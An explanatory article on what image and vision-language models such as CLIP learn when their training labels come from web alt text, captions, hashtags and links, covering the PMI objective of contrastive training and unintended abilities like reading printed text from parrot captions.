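# What models learn when their training labels come from the web's own structure

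## What does it mean to take a training label from the web's structure?

In many machine learning training sets, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give. People can write labels by hand, but the builders of the largest image and document sets have mostly taken them from what was already on the web, such as the text attached to a picture, the tags beneath it, or the links from one page to another. People added these for their own reasons, which affect what a model can learn from them.

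Chen and Gupta (2015), in *Webly Supervised Learning of Convolutional Networks*, trained an image model partly on photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using members' tags as labels. They single out the tag "iphone". Google's image search mostly returns pictures of the product for that word, but Flickr members often add it to record which device took the photograph, so it can appear on virtually any picture, whether of a dinner, a dog or a beach. The tag is correct in these cases, but it names the device, and the trainer needed a label for what the picture shows.

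A *web label* is a training label taken from something people did online for another purpose. The *intended target* is what the people training the model wanted it to learn. Here the web label is the word "iphone" and the intended target is, presumably, the presence of a telephone in the picture. The two agree on some photographs (a new phone on a kitchen table) and disagree on many others, and the data doesn't indicate which are which.

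### Objectives, representations and stages of training

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. A *training objective* is the formula that scores the model's answer against the label. The training program feeds in an example, computes the score and adjusts the weights slightly so that the same example would score better next time. Large models repeat this for billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers.

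The training objective compares the model's output for a photograph *x* with the photograph's web label *y*. It does not include the intended target *t*, which exists in the trainer's plans and perhaps in a small hand-labelled test set.

Before it gives an answer, the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its *representation* or *embedding*, so that related items lie close together. Early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. No programmer writes these features in, so what counts as "related" depends on the labels. If thousands of unlike photographs all carry the tag "iphone", training brings their representations closer together based on whatever the photographs share, which might be the proportions or colour processing of a phone camera.

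Developers usually train a model in stages. *Pretraining* uses huge, varied data to produce a general base model, and *fine-tuning* then trains that model further on a narrower set, such as a collection of radiological images. Some developers don't fine-tune the main network but keep it "frozen" and use its representations unchanged for many different tasks. Web labels are used mostly in pretraining, where the quantity of data matters most. An association that the model learns from them can carry over through its representations into an application whose designers never looked at the original labels.

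### Weak, distant and self-supervision

*Clean labels* are labels that people made or checked for the task. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has clean labels because its makers gathered pictures from the web and had people filter out the wrong ones. *Weak supervision* is training on cheaper, imperfect labels from rules, databases or the by-products of other activity. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) gives Instagram tags as one example. *Label noise* is the disagreement between such labels and the intended target.

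*The Weak Supervision Landscape* (2022) describes the weak label in the data as the result of a "weakening process" applied to a clean label that nobody observes. This description is useful for crowd workers who try to name the bird in a photo and sometimes get it wrong. It fits web labels less well, because the Flickr member never had a clean label in mind to get wrong. Calling both cases "noise" can hide this difference. Accidental errors are scattered more or less at random, whereas a habit such as tagging photos with the camera's name recurs across many people and pictures.

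*Distant supervision* is a form of weak supervision that uses an existing database to label text automatically. Its best-known use is relation extraction, the task of finding statements of fact in text, and *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with Freebase, a large database of facts. If the database records that a certain woman founded a certain company, a program finds every sentence that mentions both and labels it as stating that she founded the company, even if the sentence reports that she resigned from it. The method assumes that people mention two connected things together in order to state the connection.

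*Self-supervision* does without outside labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on an image model from Meta, explains that learning without annotations requires an artificial task to replace them. A program might hide part of a picture or a word in a sentence and have the model fill it in, so the answer comes from the item itself. *DINOv3* contrasts self-supervision with weakly supervised methods, which need images that come with other data, such as captions.

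Researchers use terms such as "self-supervised" and "weakly supervised" loosely. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with the text found beside them. The paper points out that four earlier papers on learning from paired text had called their methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively. Usage still varies: the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) classifies CLIP as weakly supervised, while *MagicLens* (Zhang, Luan and colleagues, 2024) describes training on pairs of images from the same web page as self-supervised.

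It is more useful to classify a training signal by whether it depends on somebody's decision than by its name. A caption exists because a person chose to write it, and two pictures share a page because a person put them together. When a model is trained to predict the missing corner of a photograph, the label comes from the photograph itself. The distinction is not sharp, since the next word of a web page is also something a person chose to write, but for captions, tags, links and votes, that decision is the only evidence the trainer has.

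### Who makes the labels, and what for

| Web label | Who makes it | What they make it for | What a trainer hopes it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | Page authors and site owners | To stand in for an image that a reader cannot see; to appear in image search | A description of what the image shows |
| Caption | Writers, editors, people posting their own photos | To add something to an image that the reader can see | A description of what the image shows |
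| Hashtag | The person who posts | To express themselves; to help others find the post | The name of something visible in the image |
| Co-posted images | Page authors, shops, people who post or collect pictures | To illustrate a story, show a product, keep things together | The images are related in a way worth learning |
| Hyperlink and anchor text (its clickable words) | Page authors | To send readers on, credit a source, guide people round a site | The two pages share a subject, and the words describe the page at the other end |
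| Votes and reactions | Readers | To agree, thank, show amusement, push a post up or down | The post is good, or better than one with fewer votes |

Even alt text, which seems the safest of these labels, may not describe its image. Its main purpose is to serve blind readers who use screen readers, and WHATWG (2025), the group that maintains the HTML standard for web pages, says it should replace the image rather than describe it. The page should still make sense with the words in the image's place. In one of WHATWG's examples, a page displays a rating as five small star pictures. The first star should have the alt text "3 out of 5" and the other four should have none. A program that collects image-text pairs from this page would therefore pair a picture of a single star with the words "3 out of 5". WHATWG also lists "A white house, with a boarded front door" as an example of bad practice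 because the phrase interrupts the surrounding prose, although it would be a good label for training an image model.

Site owners write alt text for search engines as well as for people who use screen readers. Google tells them it is the most important attribute for giving more information about an image, and recommends text like "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch". It also warns against "keyword stuffing", which is written only for search engines, and gives an example that starts with "puppy dog baby dog" and goes on to list breeds and cheap dog food. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical study of image-text collections, also mentions schemes that use poor alt text to game search rankings. Carelessness is more common. When WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, examined the home pages of a million leading sites in early 2025, 18.5% of the images had no alt text. Of the images that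 had it, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as a file name or the word "image".

Captions serve a different purpose from alt text. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of text for the same pictures on Wikipedia. One photograph in the article on bananas has alt text describing several bunches in a grocery store. From the caption, readers learn that Cavendish bananas are the main variety sold on the world market. Readers who can see the bananas don't need a description of them, so the caption writer adds what the picture cannot show. Machine learning researchers tend to call both kinds of text "captions", so someone who reads only a dataset's name cannot tell which kind it contains. The mixture also varies by source. Kreiss and colleagues estimate that about 91% of images on English Wikipedia had a caption and only 6% had alt text.

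The trainer's hope is partly justified for hashtags. *Socializing the Semantic Gap* (2015), a survey of research on image tags, cites several studies in which people tagged visible objects and scenes so that a general audience could find their pictures. But Veit, Nickel and colleagues (2017) stress in *Separating Self-Expression and Visual Content in Hashtag Supervision* that people use hashtags to express themselves and don't have to be objective. Different people choose different tags for the same thing, and one tag can refer to different things, as #rock does when applied to a cliff and a concert. Before training on Flickr photographs, the researchers deleted the ten most frequent tags, including #canon and #instagram, as non-visual. The most frequent remaining tag was #california, followed by #travel and #usa, although a beach in California may look like many beaches elsewhere.

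People put images together for many reasons. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Multimodal Links in Multi-image, Multi-sentence Documents*, Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2019) mention news stories with photographs, product listings with several views of one item, and encyclopedia articles with maps and diagrams. Zhang and colleagues want this variety. Their example is a camera review that shows a Nikon camera and a Nikon charger. The two objects look nothing alike, so a model could not learn from their appearance that one charges the other. The same page might also carry an unrelated advertisement, so they remove advertising images first.

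Links and votes involve less description. An author may link to a page to recommend it, dispute it or sell something, and the link text may not name the page's subject. WebAIM found ambiguous link text such as "click here" or "more" on 13.7% of home pages. A vote contains no words. A forum records the same upvote whether the voter thinks the post is accurate, funny or on the right side of an argument. The vote count also depends on how many people saw the post.

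### Why trainers accept such labels

The simplest reason to take labels from the web is quantity. MS-COCO, a well-regarded set with captions written by paid workers, has roughly 100,000 training photographs. CLIP's makers collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, February 2025) describes a set of 100 billion pairs, with text taken from alt text and page titles. Wang and colleagues attribute the small size of the earlier hand-made sets to the cost of human annotation. For some tasks, each picture is also expensive to label. Chen and Gupta wanted a model that could locate objects, which ordinarily requires a person to draw a box around every one, and they saw no way to scale that work from millions of images to billions.

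Breadth of vocabulary matters as much. Anyone who commissions clean labels has to choose the categories in advance. Radford and colleagues note that two leading weakly supervised systems before CLIP were limited to 1,000 and 18,291 categories. For CLIP, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases. Web users have already named, in many languages, obscure landmarks, dog breeds and dishes that a project manager would be unlikely to list. Veit and colleagues call hashtags a convenient compromise, nearly as structured as a list of categories but closer in richness to ordinary language.

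Hand labelling has faults too. Chen and Gupta list inconsistency, incompleteness and bias among its problems, and *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* points out that annotators can misread instructions that seemed clear to the person who wrote them. But annotators do receive instructions, so a trainer can correct them and ask for the work again, which isn't possible with 100 billion alt texts from the web.

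Trainers can filter out some of the bad labels. Zhang and colleagues drop duplicate and low-resolution pictures, and Veit and colleagues exclude "spammers" who average more than 15 hashtags an image. Radford and colleagues report that a public set of 100 million Flickr photos shrinks to 15 million when only those with titles or descriptions in natural English are kept, since many titles are file names generated by a camera. Each filter brings the labels slightly closer to what trainers want the model to learn. Filters work best on labels that are recognisably useless. They are likely to miss "iphone", because it is an ordinary noun for a physical object and a rule designed to keep such nouns would keep it.

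### The implicit objective

The *implicit objective* is what the training signal actually rewards, whether or not anyone chose it. It depends on the labels as well as on the formula. Suppose two teams use identical code to train a model to predict the word "iphone", one with pictures from Google's image search and the other with pictures from Flickr. Both written objectives give a high score to the label that came with the picture. The first team's data mostly reward recognising a phone, while the second team's data also reward guessing, from any traces in the image, that the picture was taken with an iPhone and that the owner would mention it.

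Asking what information would help someone guess the label often reveals a good deal about the implicit objective. For a hashtag, it would help to know who posted the picture. One of Veit and colleagues' models therefore takes the user as an input alongside the image, so that #rock can mean different things for different users. Most systems receive only the image, so their best strategy is to predict what people in general would attach to a similar picture, which depends on the people as well as the picture.

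The "objective" here is the score that determines how the model's weights change during training. The finished model need not contain any record of that score, and a network trained to predict Flickr tags from pixels may have nothing in it that could be called a goal. A model may also fall well short of the objective because it is too small or saw too few examples. Whether some trained systems do come to pursue goals is a separate question that requires evidence about those systems.

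## What does a model trained on web labels actually optimise?

Most models trained on web labels use one of two kinds of *loss* (the quantity that training reduces). A classifier predicts the label from the input, such as hashtags from a photograph. A contrastive model, such as CLIP, learns to score true pairs of input and label above randomly matched ones. For each loss, a short derivation gives the output that a model with unlimited data and capacity would settle on, and that output depends only on what people post.

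### The classifier's best answer

For a single hashtag, the model outputs a number q between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a photograph carries the tag. *Cross-entropy*, the standard loss for classifiers, is −ln q if the photograph has the tag and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

Suppose the model sees many photographs that it cannot tell apart, and a fraction p of them carry the tag. Its average loss on them is

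−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to q is zero, so −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = p. The best output is therefore P(posted label | input), the share of such inputs to which people attach the label. The same holds for a model that picks one label from a long list. Its average loss is a constant set by the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true posting frequencies.

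If 60% of dog photographs are tagged "#dog", a model that outputs 0.6 for them has an average loss of 0.67. A model that outputs 0.9, because the pictures plainly show dogs, has an average loss of 0.98, and training lowers its output towards 0.6.

### The contrastive model's best score

CLIP's training program takes a batch of image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, give the loss in a form equivalent to this:

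L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xᵢ, yₖ) ) + ln( exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xₖ, yᵢ) ) ]

where s(x, y) = f(x)·g(y) / τ

- N is the number of pairs in the batch, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the image and text of pair i.
- f and g are the two networks that turn an image and a text into embeddings of the same length.
- f(x)·g(y) is their dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. CLIP scales each embedding to length 1, so the dot product lies between −1 and 1.
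- τ, the temperature, is a positive number that the model also learns. A small τ magnifies differences between scores.
- exp makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over k turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all N texts in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for text i. Each half of the loss is a cross-entropy for a multiple-choice question, so by the result above, the model does best when its probabilities match the true ones.

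What are the true ones? Imagine an image x and N candidate texts. One of them came with x, and the others are random draws from the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule, the chance that candidate i is the real one is proportional to p(yᵢ | x) multiplied by p(yₖ) for each of the other candidates. Dividing every candidate's weight by the product of all the p(yₖ) leaves p(yᵢ | x)/p(yᵢ). The first half of the loss is therefore lowest when exp s(x, y) is proportional to this ratio. Taking logarithms gives

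s(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] + c(x)

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance. The offset c(x) can take any value because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. *PromptNCE* (2026) uses the same argument to estimate PMI from a language model by having it pick the true label from among distractors. The second half of the loss gives PMI plus an offset that can depend only on y, so minimising both halves at once requires the offset to be a constant.

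Van den Oord and colleagues published the link between this kind of loss and PMI in 2018. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) relates it to a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg, who showed that a popular way of learning word embeddings amounts to compressing a table of PMI values between words and their neighbours.

### A worked example with hashtags

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts show dogs, and the model can tell dog photographs from others but cannot tell one dog photograph from another. A post can carry several tags, so the classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each tag.

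| Label | On the 100 dog posts | On the 900 other posts | Classifier's best output for a dog photo | PMI with a dog photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #dog | 60 | 2 | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.062) ≈ 2.27 |
| #love | 50 | 450 | 0.50 | ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 |
| "has four legs" | 0 | 0 | 0, or no output at all | undefined (0/0) |

The classifier scores #love almost as high as #dog, because people put #love on half of all dog posts. PMI scores #love at zero, because people put it on half of all other posts too. Nobody posts "has four legs", so the phrase never appears in a true or mismatched pair, and neither objective rewards the model for learning that dogs have four legs.

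These figures come from counting posts. A trainer who feeds in one post-tag pair at a time would instead get a PMI of 1.60 for #dog and −0.67 for #love, because dog posts in this example carry more tags than average. The gap between the two is still 2.27, and only the gap affects which tag the model ranks first for a dog photograph.

### Which cues the two objectives reward

Both formulas contain probabilities of posting and nothing about meaning, so a model can lower its loss by using any property of an image that helps predict the label, whether that is the shape of an animal, a word printed in the picture or a trace left by the camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 image models for such traces. Simple classifiers trained on the models' frozen embeddings were generally best at detecting how an image had been processed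 when the models had been trained on image-text pairs. For some of these models, the classifier picked the correct level of JPEG compression, out of six, more than 80% of the time. Another test used photographs from Flickr and checked whether each one's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or not. For a CLIP model, 70% did, compared with 59% for SigLIP, another image-text model, and at most 58% for the models trained without text.

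This fits the derivation, but it doesn't show that CLIP learned about cameras from tags such as "iphone". Some models trained on clean ImageNet labels also kept strong camera traces. Ramos and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of strong augmentation, which means randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring images during training. This explanation also fits the derivation, because such augmentation would make camera traces less useful for predicting the text.

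An object can also be in a picture without getting a high score. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive scores as a stand-in for pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find objects that are present in an image but only weakly associated with it, and turned them into about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Ten leading vision-language models did notably worse on these questions, even though the objects belonged to common categories.

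The model may still learn something that people never post if it helps predict something they do post. For example, counting legs might help it separate dogs from birds. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simplified contrastive loss. Under the paper's assumptions, the best representation depends only on attributes that the text reports reliably, and an omitted attribute can be predicted from that representation only as far as it correlates with those attributes.

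### The same labels under a different loss

In the example, the two losses rank the tags differently although the labels are identical. The features learned inside the network differ less than these rankings suggest. A classifier can learn to output 0.5 for #love on every image without using the image, so its loss encourages visual features for that tag no more than a contrastive loss does. If we know how common each tag is, we can also convert the classifier's ranking into the contrastive model's by dividing P(posted label | input) by P(posted label).

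How common a text is matters more when someone uses a model's raw output to choose between labels. Models that write captions word by word learn by cross-entropy, so they estimate the probability of a text given an image. *MASS* (2025) points out that they can give a high likelihood to a wrong word simply because it often follows the preceding ones, and proposes pointwise mutual information (PMI) as a correction. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already explained when the correction helps. If texts are as common in the test as they were in training, the uncorrected probability is the right score. If every text is equally likely in the test, the right score is that probability divided by the text's overall frequency, which is the correction PMI makes. In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows people posing in a kitchen,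 but an uncorrected model may prefer "People are cooking in a kitchen" because that sentence is more common.

PMI has its own bias towards rare labels. Suppose one owner tags a single dog photograph with the dog's name, "#biscuit", and nobody else uses the tag. Its PMI with dog photographs is ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.30, slightly higher than that of #dog. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.01. Lin, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a partial correction, whose strength can be tuned on a small set of checked examples.

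### When does a PMI-optimal model classify well?

A trainer usually wants more than a good guess at what people post. Uesaka and colleagues prove a guarantee for ordinary classification. For each class, choose a set of texts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "an example of a dog" for dogs, with no text in two sets. Average the embeddings of the texts in each set and use the averages to build a linear classifier on the image embeddings. The best linear classifier on those embeddings then has a cross-entropy at most ε₁ + ε₂ + 2Δ above that of the best possible classifier of any kind, where

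- ε₁ limits the mismatch between an image's true class probabilities and the relative frequency with which people post texts from each class's set alongside it;
- ε₂ limits how far the choice of wording within a set depends on the image;
- Δ limits the gap between the learned score and PMI (plus a constant) for every possible image-text pair.

Uesaka and colleagues argue that the first two terms should be small. The sets differ only in the class name inserted into a template, so we should expect people to use each set about as often as its class occurs. The templates also contain little specific to any image.

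The first part of this argument assumes most of what is in doubt, since ε₁ measures the gap between the web label and the intended target. The assumption allows for missing labels, provided people omit them equally often for every class. But suppose that annotators asked for the main object in photographs of a dog on a sofa say "sofa" half the time and "dog" the other half, while 98% of the relevant captions mention the dog and 2% the sofa. The mismatch for these images would be 1.27, and more training pairs would not reduce it. A classifier guessing at random between two equally likely classes would lose only 0.69.

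The second condition is easier to meet, but meeting it limits which captions the templates can cover. Few people caption a holiday picture "a photo of a dog", so a narrow set of templates covers only a small fraction of what people post. A wider set would include captions such as "Rex at the beach", whose wording does depend on the image.

Even if the other terms are zero, Δ must be below about 0.35 for the bound to beat random guessing between two classes. Δ also covers the worst case over all pairs. If some image and text never occur together, their PMI is minus infinity, and no finite score is within any fixed distance of it. The theorem therefore explains why contrastive training can produce a good classifier, but it is poorly suited to certifying a particular classifier.

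Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, divide the error differently and test one of the parts. In zero-shot classification, the model has no labelled examples of the task and compares an image with a written prompt for each class. They trace the error to three sources:

- "residual dependence", which is whatever the image still reveals about the class to someone who has already read its caption;
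- "prompt bias", the mismatch between the prompts and the captions that really accompany each class;
- estimation error from a limited number of training pairs and prompts.

One test of prompt bias used ImageNet pictures that still had their original Flickr text. It replaced 18 standard templates with real captions from other pictures of the same class. About ten real captions per class were enough to match the templates, and around a hundred raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points in the best case. Templates are therefore less neutral than Uesaka and colleagues' argument requires, at least for the fairly small models in this test.

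*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a newer, weaker guarantee that rests on fewer assumptions. As the contrastive loss approaches its minimum, the model's ranking approaches the best possible one, measured by how often a relevant text scores above an irrelevant one. When the training pairs come from the web, "relevant" means that somebody posted the text with the image. The theorem doesn't assume that these web labels match the intended target, so it guarantees nothing about the target where the two differ.

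### Limits of the derivation

Real training falls short of the ideal in several ways, and some of them change the implicit objective itself.

PMI depends on how often things occur together, and for rare labels that count may be only one or two. "#biscuit" has a high score because of a single post. Li and colleagues show that the gap between the measured loss and its true value shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√m, where n is the number of true pairs and m is the number of mismatched texts that all the images share. Adding mismatched texts helps until most of the gap comes from the shortage of true pairs. The formula is more useful for predicting trends than for calculating the size of the gap, because it includes a factor that grows exponentially as the temperature falls and exceeds 10¹⁷ when scores lie between −1 and 1 and the temperature is 0.1.

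The size of an embedding limits how closely its scores can match PMI. Uesaka and colleagues show that a table of dot products between embeddings of d numbers, even with a constant added, has rank at most d + 1, meaning that it combines at most d + 1 independent patterns. The true PMI table for a large collection may need far more. Their method replaces each embedding with a weighted set of vectors, which can in theory approximate PMI as closely as desired. When they trained on 3 million pairs, this raised the average accuracy of linear classifiers on the embeddings from 67.0% to 69.0% across 13 benchmarks. The gain is modest, so the rank limit is probably not the main obstacle at this scale.

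Networks with different architectures can reach a similar loss but learn different representations. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) showed that a network of limited capacity recovers groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) showed that the type of pairs also matters. The experiments used artificial data generated from points on a sphere, with nearby points paired. When the two members of a pair could differ in every direction, a plain network recovered the original positions almost perfectly. When the members always shared one coordinate, its R² (where 1 is perfect recovery) fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five kinds of data. Networks designed to reverse the process that generated the data still scored at least 0.88. Web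 pairs probably resemble the restricted case, since a photograph and its caption tend to agree on the subject while other details vary.

*Batch composition.* The derivation assumes that the mismatched texts are drawn at random from the whole dataset. Li and colleagues give the general form, in which the best score depends on the ratio of a text's frequency among true pairs to its frequency among the mismatches used in training. If every batch contained only dog photographs, #dog would be equally common among true pairs and mismatches, and its score would fall from 2.27 to 0. The model would then lower its loss by learning whatever distinguishes one dog post from another, such as breed, setting or the owner's habits.

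Filtering posts before training changes the frequencies the model learns from. Suppose a trainer's spam filter removes 400 of the 450 non-dog posts tagged #love and no dog posts. The classifier's best output for #love on a dog photograph is still 0.5. But #love is now on only 100 of the 600 remaining posts, so its PMI with dog photographs rises from 0 to ln 3, or about 1.10, and a contrastive model would learn to treat it as a sign of a dog.

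## What do captions teach an image model that nobody asked for?

CLIP's only training task was to match images to the texts posted with them, but the finished model could also read printed words, guess which country a photograph came from and recognise what people in a video were doing. Radford and colleagues write that they noticed the reading and the place recognition during development and then put together tests to measure them.

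In zero-shot classification, using written prompts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, CLIP chose the right category for 76.2% of pictures. The original ResNet-50, trained on 1.28 million hand-labelled examples, did about as well. An earlier zero-shot attempt had reached 11.5%. The same model performs a different task when the possible answers are a list of words, countries or activities.

| Task | CLIP, zero-shot | For comparison (2021 or earlier) |
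|---|---|---|
| Recognising a word cropped from a photograph (IIIT5K) | 90.0% | 98.9%, best specialised system |
| Reading house numbers in street photographs (SVHN) | 51.0% | 96.4%, best specialised system |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 88.4% | 92.5%, a simple classifier on raw pixels |
| Naming the country, out of 211 (Country211) | 32.7% | about 0.5%, guessing |
| Naming the activity in a video, out of 101 (UCF101) | 80.3% | 98.7%, best specialised system |

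The country score comes from a version of CLIP trained at slightly lower resolution than the others. In a separate test, Radford and colleagues estimated where each photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture among a million with known coordinates and copying its position. This put 32.9% of the test photographs within 25 km of the right place, close to the results of several systems built for the purpose.

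The uneven reading scores fit what people type beside pictures. CLIP reads best when the text is digital and made up of words, as on a poster or a meme. People often repeat such words in a caption, but they have little reason to type out the house number in a street scene. Radford and colleagues suspect that captions helped CLIP recognize activities because they contain verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are all nouns.

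Which abilities appear also depends on what people choose to photograph. Radford and colleagues trained one small CLIP model on Flickr pictures and another on an equally large sample of their own web collection. The two had almost the same average zero-shot score (29.6% and 30.0%). But the Flickr model identified 48.6% of flowers and the web model only 21.7%, probably because hobby photographers post many flowers. The web model was better at cars and human activities.

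Captions also shaped which images CLIP represents as similar. Radford and colleagues used its embeddings to search for duplicate images. Photos of different footballs, or of different flowers of one species, came out almost identical because people would describe them the same way. Two copies of one picture of fur or stripes could get a surprisingly low similarity score if they had been resized by different software.

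### The encoders that followed

An image encoder like CLIP's is now usually part of a larger system that answers questions about pictures. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare 70 encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* and point out that the encoder determines what visual information the language model gets.

Newer encoders have overtaken CLIP, but most still learn from web text. *When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026) calls contrastive training on noisy image-text pairs the dominant approach. Google's SigLIP 2 (2025) scores each pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. SigLIP 2 also adds training objectives that use only the image, such as predicting hidden parts, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its labels come from WebLI, a Google collection. *CLIP Is Shortsighted*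 (2026) reports that most WebLI images have a single-sentence caption.

Some developers now mix web labels with captions written by other models. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind encoder that learns from alt text, from captions by the models PaliGemma and Gemini, and from image-only objectives. For one photograph, the alt text is a few keywords about a giant panda in China. PaliGemma's caption places the panda on a tree branch, and Gemini's adds the panda's dangling legs and the greenery around it.

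### How many captions repeat words in the picture?

Reading is the best studied of the abilities CLIP learned without anyone intending it. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this ability in LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion web images with their texts. They ran a text-recognition program on every image and compared the words it found with the words in the caption.

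The program found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in their image, or 30% when near-matches are counted to allow for recognition errors. Lin and colleagues call a caption that shares at least one word with its image a *parrot caption*. A third of all image-caption pairs have one by exact matching.

The definition is broad enough to cover both a caption that copies an entire book cover and one that only mentions a brand visible on a shoe. Many parrot captions are also good descriptions, since anyone describing a book cover would give the title. But they cause a problem in training, because a model can match them to their images by spelling alone, without recognising anything else in the picture.

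Lin and colleagues tested how much CLIP relies on printed words by erasing the words from images. They filled in each text area from the surrounding pixels and measured the *CLIP score*, the similarity between the embeddings of image and caption. Erasing any part of a picture might lower the score, so they also made control images by erasing areas whose shapes matched the text in another, randomly chosen image.

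| Version of the image | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Image with text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for shared words | 0.334 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Images that never had text | 0.322 |

Erasing the shared words lowered scores by about 0.037 on average, while the control lowered them by 0.002. Without those words, the images also matched their captions less well than images that never had text. Some scores rose when the text was erased, for instance when it was a watermark or a name on a bag. The averages probably overstate how much printed words matter on the web in general, because LAION's makers had used CLIP scores to choose these pairs.

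### What do models learn from parrot captions?

Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B. With 3 million pairs and a ResNet-50 as the image network, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was

- 0.204 with randomly chosen pairs;
- 0.228 with only images that had no text;
- 0.071 with only images that had text.

Even with the data quadrupled to 12 million pairs, the model trained only on images with text reached 0.129, below the 3-million-pair model trained on random data.

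The text in the images could lower accuracy by itself, or because the captions repeat it. Another set of runs helps separate these explanations by using only images that contain text and varying how much the captions overlap with it. When captions shared no words with the image, accuracy was 0.193, close to that of the random sample. It fell to 0.031 when at least 30% of the caption's words were in the image, and to 0.012 when all of them were. The repetition therefore seems to account for most of the loss in accuracy. The comparison isn't perfect, because captions made up entirely of words from the image tend to be shorter and probably accompany different kinds of pictures, such as covers and advertisements.

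The same data helped on tasks that need reading. Lin and colleagues pretrained BLIP, a model that can also write captions and answer questions, on 3 million pairs of each kind, then fine-tuned it for each task. The caption scores below measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Pretraining images | Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | Captions for photographs (COCO) | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | Captions that need reading (TextCaps) |
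|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.07 | 115.6 | 15.36 | 53.7 |
| Without text | 71.22 | 116.2 | 13.65 | 41.5 |
| Only with text | 68.94 | 108.9 | 19.05 | 92.1 |

Whether parrot captions are bad data therefore depends on what the model is for. A developer who wants software to handle receipts would want some of them. Even then there is a limit, because both kinds of question-answering got worse when models were trained on the pairs that depended most heavily on printed text.

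The ability to read text in images also appears late in training. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) turned 3,000 captions into images of text and had CLIP models match each image to its typed caption. The models could hardly do this until they had trained on about 200 million examples, and then they improved abruptly, whereas object recognition had improved gradually from the start. Among 114 public models, the ability appeared only in those with at least roughly 40% accuracy on ImageNet. A developer who checks only a short trial run could easily miss it.

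Park and colleagues also tested whether the models connect a written sentence with the scene it describes. Their standard-sized models matched over 70% of the pictures of sentences to the typed sentence, but no more than about 10% to a photograph of the scene. A larger model matched about 20% to the photograph. We would expect this because training compares images with texts and never compares two images, so a model gets no direct reward for placing a picture of a sentence near a photograph of the scene. It can do well in training by recognising a few words.

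### How CLIP-score filtering passes the habit on

LAION-2B excludes web image-text pairs that scored below 0.28 on OpenAI's CLIP, a cutoff meant to remove text unrelated to the image. But CLIP had already learned to recognize printed words in images, so a caption that repeats those words gets a higher score and is more likely to be kept. A model trained on LAION-2B therefore learns from a larger share of such captions than the web contained.

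Lin and colleagues found that pairs with higher CLIP scores can be worse training data. They erased the words each image shared with its caption and sorted the pairs by how much the score fell. Pairs that lost at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.380, against 0.326 for pairs whose score rose. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs from the first group reached an ImageNet accuracy of 0.005, while one trained on the second reached 0.125. Raising the score threshold to get cleaner data would have favored the pairs that taught the least about objects.

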